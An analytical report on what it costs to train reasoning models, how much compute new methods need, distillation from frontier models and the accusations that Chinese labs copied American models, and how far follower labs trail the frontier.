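The first reasoning models came out when reinforcement learning was unusually cheap, so a company that copied the method in January 2025 had little spending to match. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that spending \$1 million instead of \$0.1 million on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions.

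When OpenAI announced o3, its next reasoning model after o1, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute on which o3 had ten times as much compute as o1. Epoch AI thinks the chart counts only reinforcement learning. The earliest version of o1 on the chart solved about 25% of the problems with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which is implausible if that figure covers all its training. Khatri and colleagues report a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

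Growth this fast can't continue for long. If reinforcement learning uses a thousandth of the compute of the largest training runs, three tenfold increases would make the two equal, which would take a year at one increase every four months. Epoch AI expected growth to slow after that to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole.

Labs' disclosures since July 2025 fit this pattern. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that everything after pre-training for V3.2 took more than 10% as much compute as pre-training, compared with 3.75% for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In October 2026, Moonshot credited the gains of Kimi K3.1 Pro to much more reinforcement learning than it had used for K3.

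Meanwhile, pre-training compute stopped growing as regularly. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 broke the pattern. For a while, a leading lab could improve its models without a much larger pre-training run, which also made it easier for followers to keep up.

### Why rollouts are expensive

In pre-training, the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate the text it learns from, one token at a time. The chips spend much of that time moving the model's parameters and working memory around instead of calculating.

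As a result, utilization (the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into useful arithmetic) is low. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5–20% in the article and 1–10% in the appendix, which shows how uncertain these figures are.

DeepSeek's settings allow a rough check. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps used 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total. Suppose the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, so that the model wrote about 43 billion tokens. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and Epoch AI counts about 8 operations per parameter, 4 to generate the token and 4 to learn from it:

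$$43 \times 10^9 \times 37 \times 10^9 \times 8 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Pre-training took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. On these assumptions, reinforcement learning took 3.75% as many GPU-hours as pre-training but only about 0.4% as many operations, so each GPU did roughly a tenth as much arithmetic per hour as during pre-training.

Epoch AI had made its own estimate in January 2025, before DeepSeek published the number of answers per step. It guessed 65,536, which was 128 times too high, and arrived at $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and about \$1 million. DeepSeek's actual figure for R1-Zero was \$202,000. The cost estimate was only five times too high because Epoch AI also overestimated the chips' efficiency by assuming it would match pre-training, which partly offset the first error.

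More chips don't necessarily make a run much faster, because the longest answers can hold up each round of generation. DeepSeek generated answers in batches of 8,192, which means about 650 rounds for R1-Zero. At 50 tokens a second, roughly the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to users, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. If one answer in every round ran to the length limit and the system waited for it, those waits would add up to about 143 of the run's 198 hours. DeepSeek may have generated text faster than this during training, which would have shortened the waits. Khatri and colleagues reduced the idle time by having some chips keep generating answers while others updated the model.

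Training environments add to the expense. A maths problem needs only a reference answer, but a task that involves using a computer needs working software, suitable starting files and a program that checks the result. The system has to set all of this up again for every attempt, which is why Moonshot created some 51 million sandboxes for Kimi K3. Someone also has to design the tasks, and Epoch AI warned in 2025 that labs might struggle to find or write enough hard and varied problems. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than \$1 billion on environments over the following year, or over 3,000 times the published cost of training R1.

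### How much compute new methods need

Many useful methods came from small experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total compute for all the models its researchers had trained. Barnett also recorded the total speed of the chips the researchers used, since some methods need many chips at once but few operations.

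The transformer took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a machine with eight P100 chips, which together are less than a tenth as fast as one H100. ZeRO, which spreads a large model across many chips, needed hardly any operations, but the researchers tested it on hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they compute the same result more efficiently, so nobody had to train a whole model to test them.

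Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. Limiting researchers to eight H100s would have blocked only about half of the innovations. Limiting their total operations to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would also have blocked only about half. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives that amount as around $10^{21}$ FLOP. Eight H100s running at 30% utilization can do that many operations in about five days.

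These caps might have blocked even fewer innovations, because researchers with less compute could have run smaller tests or run their chips for longer. But Barnett counts only the experiments that appear in each paper, which leaves out failed ideas, the earlier research that a method builds on, and later work to confirm that the method still helps in large models. The count also leaves out anything that closed labs kept secret.

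The amount of compute is also rising. It grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that took a meaningful number of operations. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take $10^{24}$ FLOP, a thousand times Barnett's cap, and use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

Barnett did not study reinforcement learning, but some improvements to it also took little computing power. Liu and colleagues trained their main model with Dr. GRPO in 27 hours on eight A100 chips. Confirming what works at scale takes much more computing power. Khatri and colleagues used at least 3,500 GPU-hours for a typical test of one change, which would take eight of their chips more than two weeks. Their whole study would have taken those chips almost six years.

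### Innovations that pay off only at scale

A method can take little compute to discover and still help rich labs most. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components each saved less than half the compute. Before the transformer, the most common design for language models was the LSTM. Switching from it to the transformer and adding the newer components made small models only 7.9 times as efficient in total.

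Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the advantage of the transformer grew with compute. To reach a fairly poor loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, but to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. They extended the two curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical amount for notable models in 2023, and combined the result with estimates for other changes:

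| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes in the study | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, used because the gains multiply. Both help more in larger runs. For a developer with $10^{16}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain might be just 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware over a decade.

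This is a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope of either curve would change the figure of 352 considerably. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance as much as using about ten times the pre-training compute would have, but nobody has established whether that gain grows with scale in the same way.

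Both studies cover the transformer, and their findings about it are compatible. Its inventors needed very little compute, but large developers later gained far more from it than small ones. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and training data, took a lot of compute even to discover, because DeepMind had to train more than 400 models. An earlier OpenAI study had reached a different answer, partly because it used smaller models. Scher adds that practitioners at large labs often see ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in large ones.

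Labs may also have found methods that favour scale because those were the methods they needed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this possibility and contrasts two simple models of capability $C$, where $T$ is training compute and $A$ is the quality of the algorithms:

$$C = A \cdot T \qquad \text{or} \qquad C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

Better algorithms help every lab in the same proportion in the first model, but in the second they stop helping a lab once $A$ exceeds its compute, $T$. Suppose a poor lab has $T = 10$, a rich one has $T = 100$, and $A$ rises from 5 to 20. In the first model, both labs become four times as capable. In the second, the poor lab's capability rises from 50 to 100 and the rich lab's from 500 to 2,000, so the rich lab goes from 10 times as capable as the poor one to 20 times.

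If labs chose what to look for, a lab with few chips could look for methods that work well in small runs. Barnett expects that strict caps on compute would push researchers towards such methods. GRPO, for example, saves resources at any scale.

### What labs spend on experiments

AI companies spend most of their research computing budget on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu estimated this share for OpenAI and for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

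| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | \$5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | \$141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | \$216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and the shares of computing operations could differ because experiments use chips less efficiently than a well-prepared final run.

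In theory a follower should need fewer experiments, since it can see what worked for the leader. If it needed none, a lab with a tenth of OpenAI's research budget could afford final runs as large as OpenAI's. Neither Chinese company came close to needing none. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but without its video models that share would fall to about 12%. This figure is a lower bound because the total still includes MiniMax's research spending on video. Zhipu's share was already about the same as OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to tell how many experiments a follower can skip.

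Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and at least one other lab spent more than Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing capacity equal to 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. OpenAI's capacity had quadrupled in each of the previous two years, and about half of its compute in 2025 went to research and training. In about ten minutes, that half could supply as many GPU-hours as R1's training used.

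Leading labs have kept increasing their budgets. Anthropic spent nearly \$10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year.

### A lab with the recipe but few chips

A lab with only 512 H800 chips, the number DeepSeek used for R1, would get about 4.5 million GPU-hours from running them all year, worth \$9 million at the price DeepSeek assumed.

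| Training run | GPU-hours | Runs the lab could do in a year |
|---|---|---|
| R1's training from a downloaded base model | 147,000 | 30 |
| The same with ten times the compute | 1.47 million | 3 |
| Pre-training a model like V3 | 2.66 million | 1.7 |
| R1's training with a hundred times the compute | 14.7 million | 0.3 |

This lab can easily repeat what DeepSeek did in January 2025. It could also match one tenfold increase, like the one from o1 to o3, but a second would take all its chips for more than three years. In practice, the lab would reach its limit sooner. If it used the same share of its computing power for final runs as MiniMax, it would have about 1 million GPU-hours for them, enough for six runs the size of R1's but not for one ten times larger.

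Better methods and chips would let the lab do more with this budget, and it could run fewer experiments by adopting what richer labs publish. It could probably also find some improvements itself, since many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed only a few chips. It would have more trouble finding out which of these improvements still work in a run a hundred times larger, and it would not have enough computing power to use them in such a run.

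The evidence therefore supports the efficiency view on entering the field and the compute view on staying close to the frontier. A public method and a free base model let a small lab build a good reasoning model for a few hundred thousand dollars. But each later generation of reasoning models has needed much more reinforcement learning, and the typical new method has needed more compute to develop. The main uncertainty is whether innovations in reinforcement learning favour large training runs as strongly as the transformer did. Neither Barnett nor Gundlach and colleagues studied those innovations.

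## How much followers gain by training on frontier models' outputs

A lab with few chips can also save compute through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger reasoning model's answers. Distillation makes it hard to trace how reinforcement learning spreads between labs, because a distilled model also writes long chains of reasoning, checks its own results and does well on maths benchmarks. It can therefore look like a successful replication even if its developer did no reinforcement learning.

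Two months before R1 came out, Huang, Zou and colleagues complained in *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) that teams claiming to match o1 often distilled from other models without disclosing it. They proposed rating such claims by how openly a team described its data and methods. They belonged to the Shanghai Jiao Tong University group that had been publishing a diary of its attempts to replicate o1.

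### A thousand copied examples

Huang and colleagues trained a model on o1's outputs to show how well the shortcut worked. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a maths model from Alibaba, on ordinary solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in longer steps. They then fine-tuned it on tens of thousands of long chains of reasoning obtained by prompting o1. The resulting model solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. With answers of similar length, o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini solved 21. A difference of one problem means little, but the group had matched o1-preview on this test about ten weeks after its release, using only supervised fine-tuning.

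In another experiment, the group fine-tuned a general Qwen chat model on 10,750 examples of mathematical reasoning in Chinese and English. The model's score rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one set of open-ended requests and from 77.2 to 87.2 on another. Its accuracy on short factual questions stayed at about 10.5%, and its score on one of three safety tests fell from 92.0 to 86.5. The copied reasoning seems to have changed how the model answered more than what it knew.

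In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 training examples. They collected about 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could answer. From the rest they picked questions in 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the final set took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours, compared with 147,000 GPU-hours for R1's training.

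The fine-tuning raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%. A technique called budget forcing raised it to 56.7%, compared with Gemini's 60.0%. When the model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaced the marker with the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work.

The choice of examples mattered a great deal. Models trained on 1,000 examples picked at random, only for length, or only for variety did about 30% worse on the AIME on average. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000. Correctness mattered less, since only 53.6% of the chosen solutions were right. The model apparently learned a way of working through problems, which incorrect solutions can also show.

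*LIMO* (2025), published within days of s1, reports a similar result. Its model scored 57.1% on the AIME and 94.8% on MATH after fine-tuning on 817 examples, about 1% as many as earlier projects used. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes both s1 and LIMO as fine-tuning on small samples distilled from models like o1.

So few examples can't contain much mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the s1 result that the ability to reason is already latent in a pre-trained model. That supports the view that later training mostly brings out what the base model can already do. s1 started with a model that already solved 84% of the problems on a MATH test, so a lab with a weaker starting model would probably gain less from training on a frontier model's outputs.

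### Copied reasoning compared with reinforcement learning

Several teams trained Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters, so their results allow a rough comparison between training on another model's outputs and reinforcement learning. The scores for s1 and the other fine-tuned models come from Muennighoff and colleagues.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Alibaba's own chat training | 26.7 |
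| DeepSeek's trial run | Reinforcement learning | 47 |
| DAPO | Reinforcement learning | 50 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 examples from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 examples from Gemini | 50.0 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 examples from R1 | 63.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6 |

At this size, distillation worked better than the reinforcement learning of early 2025. The model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 beat DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning run by about 26 points on AIME, and s1 matched DAPO after a few GPU-hours of training. The choice of teacher also seems to matter. Bespoke-32B, which learned from R1, scored 20 points higher than Sky-T1, which used the same number of examples from a different teacher. Small differences in the table aren't meaningful, because each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points and the teams didn't all test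 their models the same way.

The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher. R1 got its ability from reinforcement learning on a much larger base model, which DeepSeek had to pay for before anyone could copy the result. Where the teacher's score is known, no student matched it. The model distilled from R1 scored about 7 points below R1, and s1 scored about 3 points below Gemini.

Smaller students fall further behind. Epoch AI lists the results for four sizes of Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1:

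| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but less than half on GPQA Diamond, which requires scientific knowledge. A follower that judged its progress by MATH alone would greatly overestimate how much it had copied. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

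Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces compute severalfold, based partly on two other cases. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used techniques other than distillation, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy. The saving was in data for OLMo 3 and in parameters for OpenAI's models, and neither converts directly into compute. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use, and OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts.

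The cost of distilling a model depends on the price of its outputs. Distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, which cost about \$8,800 at DeepSeek's January 2025 price. The same number of output tokens from o1 would have cost \$240,000, close to the \$294,000 of computing that DeepSeek reported for R1's training, and OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning. R1 was therefore a much better model for other developers to copy. It was cheaper, its reasoning was visible, and its licence allowed copying. The s1 team soon trained its s1.1 models on R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes.

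### On-policy distillation

Fine-tuning on a teacher's text has a weakness. During training the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, including mistakes that the teacher would not have made. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answers. For each token of the student's answer, the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to those. Cui and colleagues write the quantity to minimize as

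$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the student's answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two models agree and grows as their predictions move apart. Suppose that for the next token the student gives "So" a probability of 70% and "Wait" 30%, while the teacher gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3\ln(0.3/0.8) \approx 0.58$, and training reduces it by making the student more likely to write "Wait".

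On-policy distillation gives the student a separate signal for each token of an 8,000-token answer, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer a single score. It also works on questions that the student gets wrong every time, from which the student learns nothing under GRPO. Alibaba used on-policy distillation for the smaller Qwen3 models in 2025. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 74% on the 2024 AIME after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 68% after almost 18,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.

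By May 2026, Cui and colleagues counted on-policy distillation among the three standard tools for training a model after pre-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main drawback is that the lab needs a stronger teacher model and enough memory to run it. One variant typically cuts memory use by 40–60% by using the same model as both teacher and student. The model sees the correct solution when it acts as the teacher, and only the question when it acts as the student.

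Large developers now use the technique mainly to combine their own models. Moonshot used it to merge Kimi K3's nine specialist models. Nvidia's March 2026 paper on Nemotron-Cascade 2, cited in *MOPD-Router* (2026), names the technique in its title. *MOPD* (2026) reports that the phone maker Xiaomi used several teacher models to train MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. On most benchmarks, it matched or beat the teacher that specialized in the area being tested.

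*MOPD* also tested whether a stronger teacher from outside would help. The student was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and its usual maths teacher had been trained from the same starting point with reinforcement learning. Replacing that teacher with a much larger Qwen3 model lowered the student's score on the 2026 AIME from 65.3% to 51.6%. Training also became less stable, and one of the two runs with the outside teacher collapsed around step 18. The larger model was better at maths, but its writing style differed too much from the student's.

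The word "distillation" in a lab's technical report is therefore poor evidence that the lab copied a rival. On-policy distillation from a rival's closed model would also be hard, because customers ordinarily receive the text the model writes, not the probabilities it would assign to another model's text. A follower can still ask a closed model to grade answers from the follower's own model and use the grades as rewards.

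### The accusations against Chinese labs

In 2024, before R1's release, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security, a national security law journal. Shortly after R1 came out, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT's outputs, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). OpenAI repeated the claim on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. The company accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on the work of American labs, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

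Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly targeted Claude's coding and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude write out reasoning and grade answers against set criteria, which made Claude a reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

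The labs could have gained very different amounts from these exchanges. Epoch AI's guess that MiniMax obtained 100 billion tokens works out at about 7,700 per exchange. At that rate, Moonshot would have obtained about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.2 billion, less than a third of what it takes to distil R1. DeepSeek's use of Claude alone, unlike MiniMax's, looks too small to explain its general ability, though DeepSeek may have had other sources, and a small number of good examples can improve a model considerably.

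Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method but objects to competitors using it in breach of its terms. It argues that the Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that observers are therefore wrong to treat that progress as proof that export controls have failed. Anthropic has long supported those controls and competes with the labs it accused. It also knew the most about what happened on its own service, and its counts are more specific than anything the other companies published.

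The US government took up the accusations in an April 2026 White House memo and, in July, accused Moonshot of targeting Anthropic's Fable model, as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports. The broadest accusation came in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). It states that they extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of their strategy.

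For example, the three agencies say that Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also say that DeepSeek's reported cost of \$5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek took from other models.

The agencies' case that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy is weaker than their case that it happened. They infer that it is the core from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a lab can collect billions of tokens and still get most of its ability from other sources. The advisory does not compare the contribution of copied outputs with that of the companies' own research, data or reinforcement learning, though the agencies may have secret evidence about this.

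The dates also cast doubt on the claim about R1. The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of them, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they cannot have contributed to that release. They might have contributed to later versions, since DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 during 2025. FDD notes that some developers suspected at the time that the updated R1 had learned from Gemini. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available before R1, but neither is a reasoning model, and o1 is not listed.

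### Denials and independent tests

Scientific American reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had answered the original accusation during *Nature*'s review of its paper. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though some AI-written web pages had got into the base model's training text. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. Tunstall, the referee from Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but thought DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough not to need OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek's statement covered only R1 and OpenAI's models, not the later accusations about Claude and Gemini.

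China's foreign ministry and the Chinese embassy both rejected the agencies' accusations. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that an embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

Experiments on models that had not been trained on a frontier model's reasoning are better evidence than denials. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which could not have learned from o1's reasoning because Alibaba released it before o1 existed. Mistral is a better test of what a whole lab can achieve, because it trained Magistral without any other model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised Mistral Medium 3's score on the 2024 AIME from about 27% to about 74%. R1-Zero, which also skipped fine-tuning on reasoning examples,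 had scored slightly higher.

A lab can therefore train a strong reasoning model with the published method, without training on another model's reasoning. But Magistral still scored 6 points below R1 almost five months after R1's release, so Mistral's experience doesn't show that a lab can stay close to the frontier this way.

Training on frontier models' outputs without reinforcement learning also has limits. Epoch AI and Lambert both think a lab still needs large-scale reinforcement learning for its model to reason well across many different environments. Moonshot seems to agree, since it has invested heavily in training environments.

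### Dividing the credit

Copied outputs and reinforcement learning often work together, which makes it hard to assign each a share of the result. DeepSeek got no meaningful improvement from reinforcement learning on its own small models. Distillation took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, and a Berkeley team then used reinforcement learning to raise this to 43% with DeepScaleR. Reinforcement learning added 14 points, but it might have added almost nothing without the distillation. A large budget for reinforcement learning doesn't rule out copying either. Anthropic says labs also collect outputs to generate tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a closed model can supply the rewards as well.

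Helen Toner, who heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She says it is unclear from public information how much this helps them, but thinks it is unlikely to be the only or main reason they can follow so quickly. Distillation mostly supplies training data, so it can shorten or replace some stages of development but cannot copy a whole model.

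Toner also points to leaks as a route besides copied outputs and published research, since a training secret may fit in a single sentence. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. Some of the ability that analysts credit to distillation or Chinese efficiency may come from such leaks.

For the first generation of reasoning models, the evidence suggests that followers gained more from the published training method than from copying frontier models' outputs. R1-Zero and Magistral show that the method was sufficient, though copying let smaller developers get similar results far more cheaply. For the models of 2026, which train on coding and other long tasks, it is much less certain which contributes more. Both the alleged copying and the labs' own reinforcement learning are far larger in scale, but nobody has published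 a comparison of the same model trained with and without a rival's outputs.

By the lag formula, a threefold saving for the follower alone would roughly halve a ten-month lag, but a 1.5-fold saving would still leave more than eight months. Epoch AI's severalfold estimate supports the larger figure, but that is what distillation can save under good conditions. A lab that already has good data and training environments of its own would probably save less.

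## Whether the capability gap has narrowed since the method became public

If a public training method makes up for scarce chips, followers should have moved closer to the frontier since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Estimates from 2026 put them from a few weeks to ten months behind. Analysts compare different groups of models on different tests, and even the same scores can produce different estimates of the gap in months.

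### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, treats benchmarks as exams of varying difficulty. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, it assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability $C$, the benchmark's difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope from all the available results at once, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

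Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI gives it 151.60 points, compared with 150.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and 153.45 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to score above K2.6's level, so K2.6 was 153 days, or five months, behind the frontier. Counting from GPT-5's release would give a lag of more than eight months, but GPT-5 scored below K2.6 and was still the leading model in early November.

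Tiny differences in score can change the measured gap by months. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released two weeks before K2.6, scored 149.94, just short of GPT-5. On a strict count it was eight months behind, but with a tenth of a point more it would have been less than five months behind. Because the scores are uncertain by several points, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one, even if its score is lower, when it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

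The lag also grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model. K2.6's five-month lag would have grown to more than six months by 28 May if no better open-weight model had appeared. Epoch AI therefore averages the lag over every day in a period.

These lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. How long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level depends on how fast the follower improves from here. scaling01 put Moonshot's Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in July 2026. But the trend for Chinese models would not reach the estimated level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its limited release in April 2026. Using only Moonshot's or Zhipu's trend, which is faster, shortens this to just under nine months. The forward-looking figures are longer because the American trend is steeper, and they are also less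 certain. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

### Open-weight models and Chinese models

The split between open-weight and closed models only partly matches the split between Chinese and American models, though some reports treat the two gaps as the same. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without releasing its weights, and Meta and OpenAI have both released open-weight models.

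In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been 3.5 months behind on average since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), or 7 points on the index (0 to 14). For January to May 2026, it estimated a gap of four months, or 8 points (7 to 11). Requiring the open model to have the higher score raised that estimate to six months. The rise from 3.5 months to four is too small to prove that the gap widened, because the first estimate was so uncertain and Epoch AI changed its method between the two.

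Chinese models had been further behind, with an average lag of seven months since 2023 and a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI's analysis of data up to late 2025. Part of the difference is due to the counting method, because here Epoch AI treated models as equal only if they were within one point of each other. Another part is due to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model. It matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September, while Chinese labs had nothing as good at the time.

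The gap for Chinese models and the gap for open-weight models have since become similar, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best open-weight models now come from China. In February 2026, Lambert judged that the open-weight gap was steady at about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine months.

### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests Chinese models against American ones. Its parent agency, NIST, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were behind the best American ones, and CAISI reached the same conclusion about Kimi K2 Thinking that November. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months.

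CAISI's scale resembles the ECI, but it uses individual tasks and gives equal weight to five subjects. An extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

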